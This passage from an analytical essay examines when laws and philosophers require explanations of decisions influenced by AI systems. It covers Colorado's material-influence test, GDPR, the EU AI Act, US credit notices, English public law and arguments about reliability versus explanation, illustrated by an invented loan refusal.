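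Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that such a general exclusion breaches the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper answer.

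All this concerns the logic of the automated part, so a lender could explain the score of 560 perfectly and the applicant could still not know why the officer refused.

### Colorado's two-part test

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will regulate AI outputs that have much less influence on decisions than Article 22 requires. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced a 2024 law on AI, covers a technology only if it is used to "materially influence" an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, schooling or similar matter. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and must affect the outcome.

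The second part resembles the comparison between D(1) and D(0) but may cover more, because the statute's list of ways to affect an outcome includes "otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision. If the score and the summary would each have led to refusal on its own, neither passes the but-for test, yet both might well meet this definition.

The state's attorney general has had to write rules to make the test workable. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling or incidental. Under the second, a factor is de minimis unless it is a substantial factor, and it may be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. Suppose an officer refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's payslips but gives the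 AI's score some weight. The score would be more than de minimis under the first reading but might be de minimis under the second.

An October 6 draft adopted the second reading, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed. The trade group CCIA (2026) had earlier asked for a tighter threshold because the statute's wording is much broader than California's "replace or substantially replace".

The drafts also presumed material influence in common situations. If the system produced a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it, the deployer had to show that the output was only a de minimis factor. In the Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently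 reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so it would apply more often to more accurate tools.

Colorado's law does not cover bail, but if its presumption applied to the Dane County trial, it would cover all 716 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation and agreed with it, even though the judge would probably have agreed in about 663 of them without seeing it.

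Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the deployer has the records and staff that the applicant lacks. The August notice also allowed the deployer to respond with ordinary evidence. Under the second reading, the deployer could show that the decision-maker examined substantial other information, that this information supported the decision, and that the decision-maker had the authority and knowledge to decide. All three can be true of a decision-maker who still followed the score, so in practice Colorado's causal test partly tests whether the decision-maker did the job properly.

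According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. As Staney describes them, the presumption arises as soon as a recruiter sees the score. That would be broader than the October draft, which also required the decision to be consistent with the output. Crenshaw had asked the state to replace the consistency condition with a test of the reviewer's independence. If the state deleted the condition but kept the presumption, the final rules are worse for the Chamber than the draft it complained about.

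#### Tools that only summarize

The statute exempts a tool that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A separate exemption covers summaries if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. The August notice defined an inference as any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion.

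So the wording of a summary matters. "The applicant has two open loans and missed one payment in 2024" only reports facts, but "The applicant has a weak repayment record" is a characterization, and the tool that wrote it could lose its exemption. The summary in the loan example is harder to classify because its fault is leaving out a repaid loan. An omission can do as much harm as an unfair adjective, but it isn't obviously an inference. The exemption seems to be based on the idea that a summary passes information along unchanged, but choosing what to include always involves some judgment.

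#### What a Colorado deployer must disclose

After a refusal or another adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to correct inaccurate data, ask for human review, and request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. A lender will therefore need to include the version number in its provenance record, which it must keep for at least three years.

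The statute does not explicitly require deployers to give reasons, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would. Deployers would have to state the principal reasons specifically, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal policies." They would also have to name every source of data and disclose any score that was a principal reason, along with the data behind that score. Crenshaw asked that companies be allowed to name categories of sources instead and to keep scores private, since people might use the scores to work out how a model functions.

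Colorado lets deployers decide for themselves whether to withhold trade secrets, as long as they tell the person that they have done so. In the EU, they would have to show the trade secrets to an authority or a court. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's disclosure rules, so a rejected applicant who doubts a claim of secrecy can complain but can't sue under this law.

### European laws that cover supporting roles

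Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, including many used in credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions made by a human who relied on the system, and the explanation must then include the human's part in the decision as well as the system's.

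It is less clear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 has a start date of August 2, 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in the Act's enforcement chapter, separate from those obligations, which suggests that the right has already taken effect. A deployer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying it apply. A lender that has received a request can't wait for the question to be settled, so the cautious course is to answer the request.

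The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. EU countries had to put it into national law by December 2, 2026. Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and the platform must give written reasons for the most serious ones, such as suspending an account or refusing payment. A human must make any decision to suspend or remove a worker. If Uber had staff review every deactivation, it might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would still have to give drivers reasons under the directive.

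The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, has the lowest threshold of the three because it sets no minimum for how much automated processing must contribute. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also respond and ask for a review. For most European loan applicants, the directive will be more useful than Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

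### A refusal as the trigger in American credit law

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to send a notice after any refusal of credit, whether a model or a person made the decision. Lenders therefore don't need to work out how much a model influenced a refusal to know whether they must send one. The notice is normally due within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it.

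The official commentary on Regulation B covers a case like the invented loan, in which the lender scores applications first and sends borderline ones to a person. If the person then refuses the application, the reasons in the notice must come from both the scoring and the person's assessment. The lender therefore has to know what lowered the score and what the person objected to, but it doesn't have to work out which mattered more.

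The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published two circulars on complex algorithms, in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders can't excuse vague reasons by saying they don't understand their model, and can't choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because neither the statute nor Regulation B changed, but they no longer have the Bureau's guidance on how that duty applies to models whose workings they can't see.

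The federal notice need not mention AI. An applicant may learn that the lender found their credit history insufficient, and guess that it overlooked a repaid loan, without learning that a language model wrote a summary. Colorado's law requires lenders to disclose this information. A lender can include it in the federal notice instead of sending a second one, if that notice also meets the state's requirements.

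### Three versions of the refused loan

Suppose the lender handles the application in one of three ways. In the first, there is no officer, and the system refuses everyone who scores below 600. In the second, an officer signs each decision but always follows the score. In the third, the lender uses no score, and the officer decides after reading only the AI summary. The table shows whether each law would probably require an explanation if it applied to this lender.

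| Law | No officer | Officer always follows the score | Officer reads only the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| California | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | No, if the summary only reports facts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, once it applies | Yes, once it applies | Doubtful |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| US credit law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

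If no officer were involved, the lender would owe an explanation under every law in the table. Adding an officer who always follows the score changes little, because signing without reviewing the file is only token involvement. The lender's best defense would be that the officer examines each file and happens to agree with the score. Perfect agreement doesn't disprove this, but the lender would need other evidence, such as notes on the file or provisional decisions that officers made before seeing the score.

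Colorado has one of the broader triggers, but it would probably exempt the summary tool. California has a narrow trigger but might cover the tool, because an officer who reads only the summary has not analyzed any other relevant information and so fails the test for human involvement. A lender could argue that the officer still made a genuine decision, and I can't tell from the wording alone which argument would win.

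Under the GDPR, the officer's judgment probably means the decision wasn't solely automated. A lawyer for the applicant could argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the officer drew strongly on the summary, but a summary doesn't evaluate the applicant as a credit score does. The AI Act has an exception for systems that only prepare material for someone else's assessment, unless they profile people. The Consumer Credit Directive is a better basis for requiring an explanation, since the assessment clearly involved automated processing of personal data.

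Several of these laws would not cover the summary, which caused the wrong refusal in this example. They cover scores and recommendations well because those outputs resemble decisions. In the original example, the applicant also had a score of 560. Most of these laws would apply to that case because of the score, but the applicant might then learn about the score instead of the summary.

### Judging influence before explaining it

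Outside American credit law and the Consumer Credit Directive, a deployer often has to judge how much its system influenced a decision before it knows whether it must explain that influence. Under Colorado's law, for example, a lender must describe the technology's role in a refusal only if the technology materially influenced that refusal. To decide whether it did, the lender needs most of the information that would go into the description. Under the August draft, a deployer that could not explain how its system materially influenced a decision would be in breach.

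The lender also has to answer early. Colorado requires a general notice before a deployer uses a system to materially influence a decision, so there is no decision to examine yet. After a refusal, the lender has 30 days to answer. A randomized trial would take longer than that, and its result would not show whether a particular officer would have refused a particular applicant without the system.

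The applicant is in a worse position, because a lender that concludes the score was a minor factor sends no account of the score's role, and the applicant may never learn that there was anything to dispute. The lender has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. SCHUFA was in a similar position when it argued that it owed no account of its scoring because the bank had made the decision.

A presumption resolves this circularity by setting what the lender should assume when it doesn't know whether a score influenced a decision. The lender can then send the disclosure whenever an officer saw a score before refusing, and argue about influence only in the rare case where it needs to. Since the lender already sends a federal notice after every refusal, the added cost may be small.

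Careful wording also helps. In the August draft's example, an employer can truthfully tell a candidate that it weighted an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores, because a fixed rule combined them. No rule combines the 560 with the officer's impressions, so the lender should describe the procedure: "A loan officer reviewed your score and an automated summary of your file before refusing the application." That is accurate whatever the officer was thinking. "Our loan officer made an independent decision" is a claim about causes that the lender probably can't support.

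### English officials who sign AI recommendations

Public authorities in England must also take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision, whether or not it meets any definition of automated decision-making. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a plan to end selective schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock said a court should ask whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

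Suppose a council officer signs an AI system's recommendation to refuse someone a hardship loan. If the officer doesn't know what data the system used or what it tends to get wrong, the applicant can argue that the officer failed to make reasonable inquiries. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they were.

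The argument has limits, because English courts let the authority decide how far to inquire and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Officials also rely on engineers, doctors and accountants whose calculations they couldn't repeat. A council that had tested its system on similar cases and given the officer the results could reasonably say that it had made proper inquiries, even if it didn't know how the model worked internally.

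The duty may be more useful against a faulty summary. In 1986, Australia's High Court considered the case of a minister who had relied on his department's summary. It accepted that ministers can't read every document, but held that a decision is unlawful if the summary omits an important fact the minister is bound to consider, because the minister has then not considered it. The English Court of Appeal endorsed this reasoning in 2005. It should apply equally when a language model writes the summary. A council officer who refused a loan because the summary left out a previous loan that had been repaid could therefore have acted unlawfully, even though the same tool might be exempt in Colorado.

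This is a duty to inquire, and English common law has no general duty to give reasons, so an applicant who is refused without explanation may not suspect that the summary the officer read was incomplete. If the applicant brings a claim, the council has a duty of candor to the court and must disclose how it reached the decision, including what the officer read. A private lender has no equivalent duty of inquiry, so its applicants depend on data protection and credit law.

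## When an explanation should be required

Current laws that require explanations differ on when one is due. Anyone designing a better rule has to decide what explanations are for, because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a different explanation than members of the public who want to know how officials use their power.

### Effect on others, usefulness and suspicion

Doshi-Velez and colleagues looked for a pattern in when people, and American law in particular, expect decision-makers to explain themselves. They identified three conditions:

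- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing whether it was wrong would be useful, for example because the person affected could get compensation.
- There is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

An investor who loses their own money doesn't have to explain the loss to anyone, but a client whose money the investor lost may be entitled to an explanation. A casino can't demand that a gambler explain a winning roulette bet, because it couldn't recover the money or learn anything useful from the answer.

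Suspicion of an error can come from a decision's inputs, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. It can also come from the result, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers, or from the decision-maker's incentives. All three conditions for requiring an explanation are matters of degree, so strong evidence of an error might justify one even if the harm was small.

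A premise of the argument is that explanations take time people could spend on something better. New doctors explain their diagnoses to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

The condition about suspicion is the weakest. In the loan example, the applicant sees only a refusal, which isn't suspicious by itself. The applicant would need the explanation to discover the omitted loan, but would have no grounds to demand it without already knowing about the omission. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also accept distrust of the decision-maker as a ground, which helps, but that ground could apply to almost any lender.

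The condition about usefulness could also give an agency that offers no appeal or compensation an excuse not to explain its decisions, since it could argue that nobody would benefit from knowing about its errors.

### Acting for oneself inside an institution

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs and got none. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained, because they wouldn't have known what the score stood for or whether it was a fair measure.

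Her argument has four premises. People have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means influencing the rules they live under, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected. Opaque institutions threaten that interest when people can't realistically avoid them. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do. Institutions can provide explanations without too great a burden. The argument applies to private bodies as well as public ones if they control something as important as credit.

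To keep the burden tolerable, Vredenburgh asks institutions to state their general rules, the reasons for those rules and what people can do to meet them, rather than give a full history of each decision. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers.

Australia's "Robodebt" system shows how much people can learn from a general rule. To find benefit overpayments, it assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, the system would treat them as earning $1,000 every two weeks, including the months when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. Once people knew this method, they could correct false debts without learning anything more about their own case.

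General rules help less when the error is in one file. Even if the lender published its cutoffs and the reasons for them, the applicant wouldn't know that the summary had left out a repaid loan. An expert with access to the file might find the omission, so Vredenburgh's proposal depends heavily on such experts.

The philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. The rights they reject include a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained.

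### What governments and platforms owe the public

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) starts from power rather than from the individual. Its first premise is that organizations now use AI systems to govern, meaning to set, apply and enforce an institution's rules. The second is that such power is acceptable only if the right people hold it and follow proper procedures. The third is that power can't meet these standards unless the public can check whether it does.

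Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, nothing distinguishes the constable from a stranger giving orders. He concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

On this view, those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treats similar cases alike and who was responsible. Citizens don't need to understand how a neural network computes its results, and officials don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked.

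Lazar's argument is less useful to the person whose case went wrong, because a benefits agency could satisfy the legislature about its system as a whole without ever telling a claimant why the payments stopped. The argument also applies poorly to a small lender with many competitors, which has some power over applicants but hardly governs them.

The premise about public checking is the most doubtful. Citizens might reasonably rely on an independent auditor to confirm that a system follows the law. Lazar allows elected representatives to receive military explanations in private, so he accepts that citizens must sometimes trust someone else's understanding.

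### The case against a general requirement

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that principles requiring "explicable AI" are misdirected because the need for an explanation depends on the act, not on who or what performs it. He would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, because hitting is harmful, but he wouldn't insist on a reason when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be odd to require children in general to be explicable. Similarly, a loan refusal needs reasons whether a person or a model made it, but a move in Go doesn't.

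This seems right, but Robbins goes further. He argues that an explanation of a refusal helps only someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that a lender that knows them could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

Recognizing a bad reason for a decision is much easier than writing a complete set of good rules. A lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable reasons, and that race is not, without knowing how many missed payments should outweigh a high income. A model can learn that tradeoff from data, and a person can still reject a loan denial based on the applicant's neighborhood.

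Robbins also underestimates the harm that some tools can do. One of his examples is a program that detects cardiac arrest from emergency calls with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators. He says it can't cause harm, because an operator without the program would have missed any case that it misses. But operators may become less alert when the program doesn't flag a call, a worry he mentions in a footnote. He also says that if a tool for checking moles reports cancer, the only result is a biopsy, but the greater danger is that the tool misses a cancer.

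Maya Krishnan makes a different objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that terms such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Treating interpretability as the goal hides other ways to achieve those aims. For example, a lender can look for discrimination by comparing its approval rates for men and women with similar finances.

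Her argument depends on a good substitute being available. There often is one for patterns across many decisions, and some forms of discrimination appear only in statistics. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics can't show who was to blame for a particular decision. A refused applicant also couldn't learn from them what to contest or change.

### Costs and replies

People who learn a system's criteria from an explanation may game the system by meeting them without deserving the result. Vredenburgh gives the example of university rankings that count recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. A university could improve its facilities without making its students better off. She recommends telling people what causes good results. A loan applicant who learns that missed payments lower their credit score, and starts paying on time, has become a better borrower. Fraudsters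 and spammers are a harder problem. Lazar suggests explaining the systems that detect them to elected representatives instead of to the people affected. This protects the criteria but doesn't help someone answer a false accusation.

Requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. A developer may reject a more accurate system because nobody can explain it, or staff may choose a worse option that is easier to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest requiring explanations only in certain contexts or for a certain share of decisions, so that more complex methods can be used elsewhere. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), doubts that high-stakes decisions usually involve this trade-off and wants developers to use models that people can understand directly.

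**Trade secrets.** An examiner can test a lender's model without seeing its code by changing an applicant's income, running the model again and checking whether the decision changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this removes much of the worry about revealing trade secrets. It works well for one applicant, but someone who could run thousands of comparisons might build a reasonably accurate copy of the model, so a lender has reason to limit the number of comparisons.

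One objection to requiring explanations is the paperwork. If a lender refused 20,000 applications a year and spent ten minutes explaining each refusal, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) also counts the time organizations need to familiarize themselves with its new guidance on automated decisions. Vredenburgh replies to the objection that many legal systems already require reasons from employers and public agencies, and that software can produce some explanations cheaply.

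A doctor can often give reasons for a diagnosis later, if someone sues, but an AI system can do so only if its designers arranged to store the inputs and intermediate steps. A lender that uses such a system therefore has to pay for the ability to explain its decisions before it knows whether anyone will ask.

**False assurance.** An explanation can make people trust a decision they should challenge, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found when it tested explanations of mistaken credit refusals. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current explanation methods often can't guide what people do next, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support a judgment about blame. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare explanations produced after the fact to fool's gold and would rather ask whether a decision is justifiable.

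The most serious cost is that an explanation may mislead, which is worse than admitting that nobody knows the reason. But this objection applies only to unreliable explanations, and some explanations can be checked. For example, an applicant who is told "You missed two payments last year" can check that against bank statements.

### Canada's scale

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision about them was made. How much they must explain depends on how serious the effects could be. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive can therefore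 apply even when an AI output didn't determine the result.

Before using a system, a department completes an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and later publishes the results. The answers place the system on one of four levels. This is the scale that Canada adopted in 2019:

| Level | Likely effects | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | A general account of common results, such as a web page |
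| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | On request, after a denial |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | With every denial |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | With every denial |

A denial here means the refusal of a benefit or service, or some other regulatory action. Canada has amended the directive since 2019 and proposed further changes in November 2024, so departments must check the current appendix for their exact duties. Later versions also list what an explanation must contain, including the system's role and the main factors behind the decision.

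The scale's large practical advantage is that a department knows its duty before it makes any decisions and doesn't have to measure the system's influence on each one. But departments assess their own systems, which gives them some reason to choose the milder answer. The level also applies to the whole system, even though the same decision can affect people very differently. For example, a payment that arrives two weeks late can inconvenience one family and lead to another's eviction.

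### The American rule for clinical software

American law uses explanations to help decide whether software needs regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
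- It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that recommends a lower dose of a drug, and shows the kidney test and the guideline behind the recommendation, could be exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A program that gives only an unexplained risk score probably wouldn't be exempt, and its developer may have to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. The law thus treats a clinician's ability to check the advice as a partial substitute for the FDA's own review.

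The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and is now more lenient toward some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance doesn't change the conditions in the statute.

The main weakness is that the law is based on what clinicians can review, not what they do review. The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied could read the AI system's sources, yet they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. A clinician with five minutes per patient may not open the sources.

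### Four cases

The table applies the arguments to a large email provider's spam filter, a loan refusal based mainly on a score, a tool that marks possible tumors for a radiologist, and a fraud flag that suspends someone's benefits while an official investigates. The writers discuss only some of these cases, so several entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Argument | Spam filter | Loan refusal | Tumor detection | Benefit fraud flag |
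|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and colleagues | Rarely | Yes, if an error seems likely | Yes, if an error seems likely | Yes, if an error seems likely |
| Vredenburgh | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, with a free expert |
| Lazar | A general account | A general account, if the lender has enough power | No, if trials support the tool | Yes, mainly to the public |
| Robbins | No | Yes, so no machine learning | No | Depends on what the flag sets off |
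| Krishnan | No | Only if other checks fall short | Only if other checks fall short | Only if other checks fall short |

The spam filter is a hard case because its effects are tiny for each message but large in total. Lazar argues that a social media platform's choice to promote or hide one post matters little, but that its choices together shape public debate. An email provider could similarly cut off a small business or a political campaign from its readers. A general account of what the filter blocks, with a way to complain, would address most of this problem without showing spammers how to evade the filter.

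Lazar accepts an opaque tool for tumor detection because trials can measure its accuracy, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Under Doshi-Velez and colleagues' conditions, routine use might not require an explanation either. An explanation would be required if the tool missed an obvious tumor, since the patient may want compensation and the hospital needs to prevent a repeat.

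The fraud flag is the hardest case for Robbins's view. He sees no need to explain why a bank's system flagged a card payment, because the bank locks the card only until the customer confirms the purchase. A benefit claimant can't clear up an accusation of fraud so easily, and may fall behind on rent during the investigation. Robbins's view would be more convincing if the flag only put the file in an official's queue, but the official should still have to explain any later decision to stop the claimant's benefits.

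### Choosing a threshold

How much an AI system influenced a decision is a poor basis for deciding who gets an explanation. A spam filter usually decides alone, but most of its decisions hardly matter, while a fraud flag may be one of several things an official considers and still contribute to someone losing their home. Deployers also often can't measure influence in time. The degree of influence is more useful for deciding what an explanation should cover, because an applicant who would have been refused without the AI's score learns little from an explanation of that score.

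The possibility of appeal is a better guide to whether an explanation would be useful. Vredenburgh notes that people denied a benefit can't use an explanation to overturn the denial without an appeals process, and that an appeals process does little for people who can't tell whether to appeal. But a rule that required explanations only where an appeal exists would give institutions a reason to abolish appeals. It would also leave out people who could use an explanation in another way, such as by correcting an error in a credit file and applying again.

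Severity of harm is the best of the three thresholds. A deployer can usually judge it in advance for a whole type of decision, so designers also know what the system has to store. It concentrates the effort of explaining on decisions where mistakes do the most harm, and it applies whether or not anyone can show that the AI output was decisive. In serious cases, what the person receives and when should depend on the options open to them. A claimant with 30 days to appeal needs the reasons with the decision, while a patient may benefit more from a second reading of the scan.

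A threshold based on harm to each person would still miss small harms that a system repeats many times. If a spam filter handles a billion messages a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it blocks a million legitimate messages daily. Few of the senders need an individual explanation, but it could be reasonable to require the provider to publish the filter's general rules and error rates.

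## Whether proven reliability can replace an explanation

An email provider that publishes its spam filter's error rates offers evidence of reliability instead of individual explanations, and few people would object. This substitution is more controversial when an AI output affects a loan, a diagnosis or a criminal trial. Its defenders would rather have a system with a proven record than one that comes with explanations. Critics reply that people can't determine from even an excellent record whether the system got their own case wrong.

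### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting as if it will work. A loan applicant relies on the lender's scoring model even if they think it is nonsense, because they have no other way to get the loan. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that when people have no choice, their behavior is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust.

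Trust also involves an attitude, which *Trust and Trustworthiness* uses to distinguish it from reliance. The philosopher Richard Holton calls this attitude the participant stance, and it roughly means treating someone as responsible for what they do. A driver is annoyed when the car breaks down but feels betrayed if the mechanic lied about the repair. Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. If trust requires this stance, people rely on a model and trust or distrust the organization behind it.

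*What makes a Good Auditor?* (O'Neill, 2009) argues that judging whether a person or organization is trustworthy requires evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Test results for a lender's model are good evidence of reliability, but they don't show whether the lender is honest about how it uses the model. O'Neill also thinks raising trust is the wrong aim, because people benefit from trusting others only if they place their trust well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud, while some parents distrusted a safe measles vaccine.

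O'Neill thinks people can place trust sensibly when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Both reliability claims and explanations can fall short of this standard. A loan applicant can't check a claim of 95% accuracy without the lender's data, and can make little use of an explanation that lists 40 weights.

### The case for reliability

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already depends heavily on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a theory of the disease implied that this would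 stop it from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many also expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took large doses got more cancer and died more often.

London limits his claim to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. A structural engineer can calculate why a bridge will hold, so it makes sense to ask for the calculation. But London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice." Where the causes are poorly understood, he wants an AI system to be carefully tested on the exact task it will perform and permitted only for that task.

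London is less convincing about a well-known counterexample. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. He is right, and a hospital that retrains its model on treated patients makes the same mistake. But the researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules, whereas a test on past patients would have counted the low ratings as correct.

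Computational reliabilism turns the preference for tested systems into a theory of when someone is justified in believing a computer's output. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops it for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody knows how the algorithm works inside. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases.

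Durán and Formanek identify four sources of evidence that a system is reliable. For a tool that finds tumors, they would look roughly like this:

- **Verification and validation:** the software does what its designers intended, and its results match biopsies.
- **Robustness:** the results hold up when someone changes the scanner settings slightly.
- **History:** similar tools have succeeded or failed in other hospitals.
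- **Expert knowledge:** radiologists and engineers who understand the problem built and checked the tool.

A high test score alone doesn't show that a system is reliable, as Durán illustrates with a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish convicted or wanted people from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not come from memorizing noise. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because a technically correct classification doesn't justify believing that someone with a certain face is a criminal. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggest that the network mostly learned to tell slight smiles from frowns.

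This lets Durán avoid an absurd conclusion, but it also narrows the gap between the two camps. If experts have to judge whether a result makes scientific sense, establishing reliability requires some understanding of why the system should work at all, though not an explanation of each output.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a practical case for relying on proven performance rather than explanations in patient care. The usual way to explain an opaque model is to fit a second, simpler model to its outputs, but the resulting reasons may not be the real ones. This can give doctors a false sense of understanding, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding." Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators examine how well a tool performs when its intended users use it, and require well-designed clinical trials at least for riskier tools.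 Doctors already prescribe drugs whose trials they have never read, because they know that the FDA and other experts have examined the evidence.

Many tools, however, have had neither a trial nor an explanation. When Babic and colleagues wrote, most AI medical devices on the American market had reached it by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The argument that trials protect patients better than explanations do does not support using a tool that never had a trial.

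They also make an exception when a system predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines. In that case they want a model that people can understand directly, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires everyone to know the rules in advance.

### What a good average can miss

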